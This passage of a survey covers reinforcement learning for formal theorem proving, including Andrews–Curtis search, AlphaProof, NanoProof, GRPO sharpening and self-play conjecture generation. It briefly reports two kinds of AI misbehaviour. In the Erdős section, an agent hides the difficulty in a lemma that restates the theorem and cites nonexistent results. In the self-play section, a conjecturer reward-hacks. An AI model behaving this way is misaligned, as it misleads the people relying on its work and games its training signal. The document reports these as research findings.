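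They tested one small model on one artificial task and acknowledge that mathematics may behave differently. Their remedy also needs easier problems that the model can sometimes solve. The HOL Light loop that stalled at 7% fits the pattern, since supplying it with successful proofs restarted its progress.

### Rewarding single tactics

A proof assistant gives more feedback than a graph puzzle because it checks every tactic. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this feedback to train language models that write a whole Lean proof at once. If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all those after it score −0.1.

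Kim and Yun then subtract the proportion of successful attempts at the theorem from each tactic's score. They apply the result to the tactic's first token, which usually determines the kind of tactic, in addition to the usual reward for the whole proof. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the tactics in the successful ones get 0.75 and those in the failed ones get −0.30 or −0.35. If none succeed, every tactic gets −0.05 or −0.1.

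Unlike a plain binary reward, a penalty that is larger for tactics Lean rejects teaches the model something even about a theorem it never proves. The part of the penalty that all tactics share averages out, leaving a slight preference for tactics that Lean accepts. But Lean also accepts tactics that achieve nothing, such as swapping the two sides of an equation and then swapping them back.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows the share of test theorems the models proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists mainly of competition problems, and ProofNet of undergraduate mathematics.

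| Further training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Reward for whole proofs | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Reward for tactics | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combination did best or nearly best everywhere, but the gains are small. On ProofNet, STP-Lean improved from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts per theorem, but did not improve with 64. The models may also have gained little from being told which tactics were sound. When Kim and Yun gave all tactics in a failed proof the same penalty, STP-Lean still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, though it fell to 18.1% on ProofNet. Both models could prove more than half of MiniF2F before this training began, so the experiment tested what tactic rewards add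 to a capable prover, and it remains unknown whether they could help a model that cannot yet prove anything.

### The Andrews–Curtis problem

The Andrews–Curtis problem from group theory is useful for studying what happens when many problems stay unsolved, because a solution is just a sequence of moves, with no tactics, premises or libraries involved.

A presentation describes a group by its generators, here x and y, and its relators. The relators are strings of x, y and their inverses x⁻¹ and y⁻¹, and the presentation declares each of these strings equal to the identity. The presentation ⟨x, y | x, y⟩ makes both generators equal to the identity, so it describes the trivial group, which has only one element. Many more complicated presentations describe the same group. In 1965 James Andrews and Morton Curtis conjectured that any of them with as many relators as generators can be reduced to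 the simple one by three kinds of move:

- replace a relator by its inverse;
- multiply one relator by another;
- conjugate a relator, which means putting a symbol in front of it and the inverse of that symbol behind it.

A symbol next to its own inverse cancels. The presentation ⟨x, y | xyx, xy⟩ takes five moves:

| Move | Relators afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | xyx and xy |
| Conjugate the first relator by x | xxy and xy |
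| Invert the second | xxy and y⁻¹x⁻¹ |
| Multiply the first by the second | x and y⁻¹x⁻¹ |
| Multiply the second by the first | x and y⁻¹ |
| Invert the second | x and y |

The most famous unsolved case is AK(3), named after Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby. Its relators, which have 13 symbols in total, express the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy. It is easy to prove that these equations describe the trivial group. The second gives (xy)x(xy)⁻¹ = y, so conjugating both sides of x³ = y⁴ by xy turns the left side into y³. The right side becomes xy⁴x⁻¹, which equals x · x³ · x⁻¹ = x³ = y⁴. So y³ = y⁴, which means y is the identity, and then x is too.

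This argument uses the equation x³ = y⁴ three times. The Andrews–Curtis moves don't allow that, because there are only two relators and each move overwrites one of them. Nobody has found a sequence of moves that reduces AK(3), or proved that none exists. *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (Carreras, 2026) reports that all two-generator presentations of the trivial group with a total length of up to 12 can be reduced, and that those of length 13 either can be reduced or are equivalent to AK(3).

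An agent that receives a reward of 0 cannot tell whether the path is too long for its budget or does not exist, and a timeout in proof search is ambiguous in the same way. Ali Shehper, who led the best-known study of the problem as a reinforcement-learning task, told Scientific American that nobody knows in advance whether paths exist.

### Greedy search against PPO

*What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning* (Shehper et al., 2024) uses 1,190 presentations from the Miller–Schupp family of potential counterexamples to the Andrews–Curtis conjecture. It compares learned agents with breadth-first search and with greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation found so far.

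Their best agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a refinement of REINFORCE that limits how much a single batch of experience can change the policy. For each action, training maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out better than predicted, raising its probability above 0.12 in that round doesn't increase the objective any further.

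Greedy search outperformed both breadth-first search and PPO. With a budget of a million nodes, meaning presentations visited, it solved 533 of the 1,190 problems, while PPO solved 457. PPO was still the strongest of the learning algorithms tested, ahead of an AlphaZero-style one.

*The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with a reward similar to the best one from the earlier study. The agent gets 1,000 for reaching the trivial presentation. Every other step carries a penalty equal to the total length of the new presentation, capped at 10. The agent therefore gets a reward at every step, but the reward is flat wherever the length is 10 or more, so near AK(3) the agent loses 10 per step whichever way it goes. Every presentation shorter than 10 is already known to be reducible, so for the hard cases the shaped reward behaves like an equal penalty for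 every failure.

### Two humps and the valley between them

Fagan and colleagues first improved the moves by using *substitutions*. A substitution treats each relator as a ring of symbols, which can start anywhere. It rotates both rings, inverts one if necessary, and joins them at a point where at least one pair of symbols cancels. In the example above, one substitution turns xyx into x and another turns xy into y, so the solution takes two actions instead of five. However, there are more actions to choose from. For AK(3), whose relators have 7 and 6 symbols, there are 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 candidates before the system removes those in which nothing cancels. Sergei Ivanov proved that substitutions are enough to solve every case if the conjecture is true.

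With substitutions, greedy search needed only 614 nodes to match what had previously taken a million. A larger budget then brought rapidly diminishing returns.

| Method | Solved, out of 1,190 |
|---|---|
| Greedy search with basic moves, 1 million nodes | 533 |
| Greedy search with substitutions, 614 nodes | 533 |
| The same, 10,000 nodes | 604 |
| The same, 100,000 nodes | 634 |
| The same, 1 million nodes | 640 |
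| The same, 10 million nodes | 640 |
| PPO with basic moves | 457 |
| PPO with substitutions, average of five runs | 588 |
| PPO with substitutions and extra practice problems, average of five runs | 607 |

Raising the search limit from 10,000 nodes to a million solved 36 more presentations, and raising it to 10 million solved no others, which left 550 unsolved. Fagan and colleagues describe the difficulty of these problems as having two humps. The search solves some presentations almost at once, no method has solved others, and very few lie in between. To get more of these intermediate problems, they enumerated 213,946 presentations of the trivial group of length up to 19. Greedy search solved 125,192 of these within 10 million nodes, half of them in about 50 nodes or fewer. Only 1,007 needed between 5,000 and 10,000 nodes.

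The zero-reward barrier is so damaging here because there are few problems of medium difficulty. An agent that has learned to solve the easy problems learns nothing new from them, and it gets no reward on the hard ones. No agent ever solved any of the 550 unsolved presentations, and Fagan and colleagues even found that PPO did better when they left these out of its training.

The measurement depends on the search method. The horizontal axis counts the nodes visited by a length-driven search, which is bad at finding solutions in which the presentation must first grow. Changing the moves removed 107 problems from the hard hump. The remaining 550 failures are not all independent. Fagan and colleagues sorted them into 261 classes of equivalent presentations, though Carreras notes that Fagan's group did not publish the paths behind this classification.

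### Making problems of middle difficulty

Scrambling a solved state produces useful practice problems for Rubik's cube, which has a finite number of states, but rarely does so for the Andrews–Curtis problem. There, a learner needs problems whose known solutions pass through longer presentations. Random moves away from the trivial presentation mostly lengthen the relators, so a search that keeps shortening them easily returns to the trivial presentation. Scrambling AK(3) has the same flaw, because the search shortens the result to AK(3) again.

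Fagan and colleagues used automorphisms, which rewrite the generators throughout a presentation, for example by replacing every x with xy. If a presentation can be reduced, so can its rewritten version, because applying the automorphism to each step of the old solution gives most of the new one. But the new solution may have to pass through much longer presentations. Greedy search solves AK(2) easily but has great difficulty with some of its rewritten versions.

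They then trained a *generator* to choose automorphisms that make problems as hard as possible for greedy search, the *solver*. The generator loses 10,000 points if the solver succeeds within 10,000 nodes. It gains points for long solutions, for the number of nodes visited and especially for solutions that require a large temporary increase in length. Its problems were clearly harder than those made with random automorphisms, and many were beyond the solver's budget. All of its problems have solutions, since the generator always starts from a solved presentation. Applied to the enumerated collection, the trained generator produced more than 1.1 million hard presentations of length up to 30.

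As a way of making difficult problems with guaranteed solutions, this succeeded. As training data, the new set was no better than the enumerated collection it came from. PPO solved an average of 588 benchmark problems without either, 607 with the enumerated presentations and 605 with the generated ones. The generator's objective may be part of the reason, since it rewards problems that defeat greedy search, not ones that the PPO agent can sometimes solve. The sampling rule may also have wasted practice. It gives a presentation the weight

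w = (1 − s) / √(1 + n), with s = (times solved) / (n + 5)

where n is the number of attempts so far. After 100 attempts, a presentation that the agent has never solved has a weight of 0.10, and one it has solved 50 times has a weight of 0.05. The rule therefore prefers the problem with no successes to learn from.

The trained agent found much shorter solutions than greedy search, especially for the harder problems, because it had learned when to let a presentation grow. Fagan and colleagues conclude that further progress will require learning, but in their results so far, greedy search accounts for all 107 new solutions, and PPO solved no problem that greedy search had missed.

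### Whether AK(3) has been settled

AK(3) was still open in late November 2026. In *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples* (25 November 2026), Fagan and McCammond call the Andrews-Curtis conjecture "wide open, likely to be false". They work with a more permissive version that also allows adding and removing an extra generator, and AK(3) is unresolved under that version too.

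In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI presented counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere must also have the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that there are two proofs and that the Lean version follows one of them. Every potential counterexample to the Andrews–Curtis conjecture yields a potential counterexample to the Poincaré conjecture, but a counterexample to the Poincaré conjecture doesn't by itself show that AK(3), or any other presentation, is irreducible.

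Work on the hardest cases has mostly shown that some unsolved cases are equivalent to others. Carreras studied six presentations of length 14 that Shehper and colleagues' greedy search had failed to solve. He found explicit paths from two of them to AK(3), one only 22 basic moves long, and a small program can check each path in under a second. Shehper and colleagues had stated that two others were also equivalent to AK(3) but had published no paths, and Carreras could not find any.

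His searches suggest how long presentations may have to get along the way. Substitutions can turn one of the presentations he connected to AK(3) into AK(3) without the length ever exceeding 19. For the two he could not connect, he exhaustively searched 13.5 million states and ruled out every substitution path that stays at or below length 26. A path may still exist that reaches length 27 or more, or that uses basic moves other than substitutions. A search that prefers short presentations would have to exhaust a huge number of them before trying one nearly twice as long as the starting point.

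### How far the pattern carries over to theorem proving

Fagan and colleagues write that mathematical search problems often split into easy and very hard ones, with few in between, but they measured this only in the Andrews–Curtis problem. Some theorem-proving results look similar. In experiments by Aygün and colleagues, the prover E solved only 4% more problems in seven days than in one hour. The TPTP library, however, has many problems of intermediate difficulty, and Suda's prover could make progress on it from a random start. Whether intermediate problems are scarce seems to depend at least as much on the problem collection and the prover as on mathematics.

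When no attempt succeeds, theorem proving also offers ways forward that the Andrews–Curtis problem lacks. Fagan and colleagues mention intermediate feedback, although the modest gains from tactic rewards suggest that its benefit is limited. The ability to reuse proved results probably matters more. A prover can store a lemma and apply it repeatedly, as in the short argument that AK(3) describes the trivial group, whereas Andrews–Curtis moves overwrite their own intermediate results. Hindsight relabelling also works better in theorem proving, because a failed search still derives true statements, some of them useful. In the Andrews–Curtis problem, a failed search that starts at one presentation and ends at another shows only that the two are equivalent, and if the first was hard to reduce, the second is usually no easier.

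The comparison is therefore closest for provers that work without lemmas on a fixed list of statements, some of which may be unprovable. The usual remedy is to add easier problems, which people can provide or the system can try to generate through self-play. Broad mathematical training does not guarantee success on this task. In *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that language-model provers that did well on competition problems failed on tasks related to the conjecture, although much stronger models have appeared since.

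## Starting from a pretrained language model

Easier practice problems help a stalled prover only if it can solve some of them, and a prover that starts from a pretrained language model usually can. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) gave such a model 32 attempts at each of 9,600 Lean theorems, and it proved 7,707 before any reinforcement learning. The score overstates the model's ability, because the group had mostly picked theorems that an earlier prover had solved. Still, Aygün and colleagues' prover solved only six of 143 field theory problems before training.

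Pretraining also makes a much larger set of moves usable. A language model writes each tactic as text, together with its premises and any terms it needs, so it can name a witness or state a lemma, which the fixed menu in HOL Light did not allow. An untrained network could not make use of this freedom. NanoProof, a small open prover, has a vocabulary of 50,441 tokens, so choosing at random would produce a particular four-token tactic about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ tries. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, consider supervised training necessary before reinforcement learning because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. The drawback is that pretraining brings a great deal of human mathematics into the system before it proves anything.

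### What went into AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its network has 3 billion parameters, proposes tactics and estimates the value of a state. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, give the quantities of data for the three stages of training:

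| Stage | Human material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text | 300 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Steps from human Lean proofs, each pairing a state with the tactic used there | 300,000 steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems in ordinary language, without Lean proofs | About 1 million problems |

In the last stage of training, AlphaProof learned from its own proofs, but it doesn't count as a system trained without human proofs because it had already been fine-tuned on 300,000 steps from them. It also used Lean's tactics and library, which people wrote.

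A second model translated the million problems into Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this was a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, with extra training for the task. Each training example contained a problem, the reasoning behind the translation, and the finished Lean statement. The model wrote about 80 versions per problem, or 80 million statements in all. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a faulty translation that made a statement false could yield a proof to learn from.

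Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof's search, which closely follows AlphaProof's. To prove a goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but it then has to prove every subgoal that the tactic leaves. It treats these subgoals as separate branches wherever it can, but some have to stay together. For example, one can prove 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, but a value of m that satisfies the first inequality may violate the second.

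The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics on its longest branch. Suppose a proof opens with an induction and then needs one tactic for the first case and four for the second. The longest branch has five tactics, so the reward is −5. The value function predicts this reward for the goals still open, so it estimates how much work is left, whereas the value functions in earlier sections estimated the chance of success.

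Unlike rlCoP with its bigsteps, AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem and does not commit to any step until it finds a proof. It can also return to an earlier goal and sample new tactics there, because the network's first few suggestions may all be wrong.

A component called the matchmaker selects which theorems to practise on. After some initial attempts, it lowers the priority of theorems the prover has proved several times in a row and of theorems it has never proved, so practice concentrates on problems the prover solves some of the time. By contrast, the sampling rule that Fagan and colleagues used for the Andrews–Curtis problem gave priority to problems with no successful attempts.

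Translating the practice problems took more computing than the reinforcement learning itself. Kripner and Straka cite 100,000 TPU-days for the translation and 80,000 for the reinforcement learning, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof can also train for a single hard problem. During the 2024 Olympiad, it generated variants of the contest problems and ran its training loop on them, reinforcing each proof it found, until it reached a full solution. Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives examples such as the same claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, there were hundreds of thousands of variants per problem.

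This gets around the zero-reward barrier, because a prover that fails every attempt at the original claim may still prove it for even numbers, and the update rule can reinforce that proof. The variants are also closer to the target than a general collection of easy problems would be. But what the prover learns may not transfer to the original claim, since a proof for even numbers may depend on their being even, much as FLoP's shortcuts depended on equations whose parts happened to match.

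The method takes a lot of compute. Kripner and Straka cite 500 TPU-days per problem, equivalent to about 170 chips running for three days. Without the method, longer search helps only moderately. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of research-level statements in Lean, includes a test of a slightly improved AlphaProof that did no training on variants. This version solved 43.1% of one problem set with 1,000 simulations per problem and 48.7% with 16,000.

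### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

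The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result does not test the automatic translator.

Humans also helped find the answers. Four of the problems asked for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer before anyone can prove it. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python and a collection of hand-written examples. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems. One of the four was Problem 5, one of the two combinatorics problems AlphaProof missed, so the difficulty there was the proof. Nature Asia (2025)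 reports that the developers acknowledge limitations on other forms of difficult problems.

### What a small open version achieves

AlphaProof's code and data are not public, so it is hard to find out which parts matter. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, an open system of the same type with about a third as many parameters. They pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related text, then fine-tuned it on 258,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. For reinforcement learning, they used 96,967 statements that other researchers had translated into Lean. This stage took 45 hours on four accelerators.

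NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computing in total, or 17,000 times as much counting only its reinforcement learning. The larger figure assumes that AlphaProof trained on variants of all 244 test problems, and NanoProof's total excludes the computing used to translate its practice statements. NanoProof cannot yet handle problems from the Olympiad or from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Provers built on large language models also do far better on MiniF2F, with 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover.

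NanoProof is small enough that some practical problems are easy to see. In a typical run, the model repeated suggestions at 32% of the states, which left fewer distinct tactics to try. Limiting how often the same first token could appear raised the success rate by two percentage points in short searches. Of the otherwise valid tactics, 18% led back to a goal that the search was already trying to prove. The proofs also contained many unnecessary steps. Automatic clean-up shortened one proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to three. NanoProof trains on the shortened proofs so that it doesn't learn to produce the unnecessary steps.

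NanoProof's search also produced 12 invalid proofs that passed the checker, because an older version of the tool that connects provers to Lean did not send each step to Lean's kernel. Kripner and Straka fixed the fault and now recheck every finished proof in Lean itself.

### Does reinforcement learning find new proofs?

If the pretrained model can already find many proofs, reinforcement learning might only make it find the same ones more often. In a 2025 paper cited by He and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argue that training language models in general on checked answers concentrates their output on correct answers they would have produced anyway, given enough attempts. Researchers call this *sharpening*. Formal proving is a good place to look for it, because a checker can test thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

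Suppose a model proves a theorem with probability p in each attempt. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, known as pass@N, is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

He and colleagues work out what happens if training raises p by a fifth:

| p before training | p after training | Change with 1 attempt | Change with 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/5 | 50% to 60% | None, already near 100% |
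| 1/512 | 1.2/512 | 0.20% to 0.23% | 63% to 70% |

To do better with many attempts, training therefore has to strengthen proofs that the model rarely finds.

The group tested whether it does, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that is standard for language models. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and gives attempt i the advantage

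Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

With 8 successes in 32 attempts, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all attempts fail or all succeed, the advantages are zero.

He et al. started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a language model that writes whole Lean proofs, and trained it further with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did clearly better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

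To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each training theorem by their probability under the original model. Training usually made the most likely proofs even more likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Nothing in GRPO's objective favours likely proofs, so they suspect a bias in the optimiser. They found the same pattern in a small artificial task with 128 actions.

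Their remedy pays less for obvious proofs. A correct proof earns

r = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G

where G is the number of attempts and the likeliest attempt has rank 0. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it was the likeliest attempt and 0.99 if it was the least likely. A second remedy is to take more update steps on each batch. The likelier proofs soon reach the clipping limit that GRPO shares with PPO, so the later steps work on the rest.

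The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved during a single pass through them, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Three update steps per batch | 8,006 |
| Extra reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Extra reward and two update steps per batch | 8,065 |

All the modified versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty alone prevented the decline with many attempts but improved results only a little. With the extra reward, the model did better than the original on the held-out theorems even with many attempts. However, the extra reward led to slightly worse results with one or two attempts.

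These results support Yue and colleagues' description of standard training, but show that the narrowing can be avoided. Each theorem appeared only once in training, so the model's gains in the table must come from practice on other theorems. Training therefore raised the probability of proofs the model had never sampled.

Other results from formal proving are mixed. DeepSeek's own version of the same prover, also trained with GRPO, proved 87.5% of He and colleagues' held-out theorems with 128 attempts each, compared with 83.1% for the original. Kim and Yun's tactic rewards improved one model on ProofNet with 32 attempts per theorem but not with 64. Dang and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, also found the narrowing in expert iteration and reduced it by blending the trained weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. The overconfident policies in plCoP had a similar problem, and a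 reward for spreading probability across more options helped there too.

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives almost any proof some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly all of them. Raising a proof's chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand can be called sharpening, but in practice it turns an unsolved theorem into a solved one. So whether training has added anything depends on how many attempts the original model gets. He and colleagues stopped at 512, although they note that other provers keep finding proofs up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. They also chose theorems already known to be provable, and worked with short proofs and a model that does not reason at length before writing a proof. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about theorems for which every attempt fails.

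### Formal proving in late 2026

Competition problems no longer distinguish the best systems. *Eureka* (2026) presents a free proving service that solved 670 of the 672 Putnam problems in *PutnamBench*, a Lean benchmark. The service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model with public weights, without task-specific training, and runs it in a loop that feeds back Lean's error messages. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two agents that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam and a third, Aristotle, that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

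Open research problems are a harder test. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the agent AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled nine of them for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

In Nexus, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch, which may contain unproved lemmas, and AlphaProof tries to prove them. Problem 125 concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. In one attempt, AlphaProof proved the easier lemmas but failed on the central one. Gemini then split that lemma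 into smaller steps, first showing that some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4, and then using this to find gaps between the sums. AlphaProof proved all the steps in under three minutes, which established that the answer is no.

A proof is either complete or not, so the agent can't tell from that alone which sketches are promising. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had another language model compare sketches and rate them the way chess players are rated. The agent mostly continued from the highly rated ones.

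The group then tried simpler systems on the same nine problems:

| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full agent: Gemini, AlphaProof and rated sketches | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean | 9 |
| The same loop with smaller Gemini models | 0 |
| AlphaProof's tree search alone | 0 |

The simple loop cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the problems, but about half as much on most others. The comparison favours the full agent because the group chose nine problems that agent had solved. Even so, the strength of the general language model evidently mattered more than AlphaProof's specialised training.

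The agent did not solve the other 344 problems within 3,000 rounds of work. In a sample of these failures, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on supposedly published results that didn't exist. The agent could state any number of lemmas, but it still struggled to find ones that made the problem easier.

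Counts of solved Erdős problems need some care. The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and two of them are variants of the main question. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts check that each of the nine Lean statements matched the original problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses another project that had 13 successes among 700 problems labelled open, but some of the answers were already in the literature.

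Formalising known mathematics has gone further. Anthropic has used AI to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine the work. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, but the proof compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

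The same post explains that a successful check doesn't show that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. For example, a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

People have known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so Anthropic's AI had to write out and complete existing mathematics in Lean, not discover why the theorem is true. The Erdős results are new, but the model that produced them was trained on a vast amount of human mathematical writing. *Eureka* used no task-specific training, but its language model was also pretrained on human writing. None of these achievements shows how far a prover could get without human text. A direct test would run the same reinforcement-learning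 loop from random weights and from a pretrained model, with the same problems and budget. NanoProof is small enough to make this comparison practical, but Kripner and Straka report only runs that start from the pretrained network.

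## Language models that generate their own practice problems

A prover that starts from a pretrained language model can still stall on a fixed list of problems because it finds too few new proofs to learn from. In *STP*, after their model had proved 11.4% of a large set of statements, Dong and Ma (2025) sampled 2.5 million proof attempts for the remaining 79,000. Only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000, so retraining on them had almost no effect.

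In STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), the model writes extra problems that it can sometimes solve. Minimo works on the same principle, but STP starts from a pretrained model that writes statements and whole proofs as text in Lean or Isabelle.

### What the conjecturer sees and what it learns from

One language model serves as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and usually one lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. Given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but has a similar proof. Other conjectures were less natural. Given that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, it conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is weaker than the original fact, which implies that the remainder is always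 0.

The model first learns this task from human libraries. Dong and Ma collected pairs of theorems that appear in the same file and have proofs that use the same lemma. They trained the model to write the second theorem from the lemma, the first theorem and that theorem's proof. STP therefore depends on human proofs even before the loop begins.

In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every unproved statement on the list and at a similar number of conjectures. A conjecture becomes training data for the conjecturer only if it meets three conditions:

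- Between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeed.
- A successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- The shortest proof is not unusually short for the length of the statement. Dong and Ma drop the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length.

The last condition is meant to remove problems that are hard only because their statements are complicated. Dong and Ma also had to keep the conjectures varied, because in early experiments most of them ended up being about algebraic manipulation, even when the original theorem was about number theory. STP therefore matches each unproved statement on the list with the most similar conjecture and gives that conjecture more weight in training, up to a limit. A conjecture that resembles none of the unproved statements gets no weight.

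### STP against expert iteration

For the Lean experiments, Dong and Ma started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, also used by He and colleagues. Over 48 rounds, the model generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated automatically from ordinary language. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%, but with a different model. When Dong and Ma ran expert iteration from the same starting model as STP, STP proved more statements for the same number of generated proofs.

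In Dong and Ma's Isabelle experiments with Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), the prover found only 131 correct proofs in 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements, at a stage when it could prove at least 47% of the generated conjectures. The conjectures therefore probably gave it many more correct proofs to learn from. When Dong and Ma switched partly trained STP models to expert iteration, the models improved more slowly than they did with continued STP training.

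Dong and Ma examined 20 random LeanWorkbook statements that remained unproved and judged 13 of them unprovable, often because an assumption was missing. From this small sample, they estimate that a perfect prover would solve between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. The midpoint is about 54%, so STP may have proved roughly half of the provable statements.

The prover also improved on other problems. With 3,200 attempts per theorem, it proved 65.0% of MiniF2F, compared with 53.3% for the starting model, and 23.9% of ProofNet, compared with 21.0%. The conjectures contributed to this improvement, since the result on MiniF2F with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3% when Dong and Ma left proofs of the conjectures out of the final training. *Propose, Solve, Verify* has since applied the same kind of loop to computer programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness.

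### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play with language models tends to stall in long runs because of reward hacking, where the conjecturer learns to earn a high reward without writing problems that help the prover. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide that rates the quality of each new problem. All three roles start from the same language model but have separate weights, and the guide's weights stay fixed during self-play.

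A round of SGS works as follows:

1. For each target problem that the prover has never solved, the conjecturer writes one simpler problem that should help with it. STP starts from solved theorems instead.
2. The prover makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new problem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The prover trains on its correct proofs, and the conjecturer trains on its rewards.

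The conjecturer's reward for a problem is

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds, or if the problem is among the 30% with the highest solve rates in the batch. The guide's score is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

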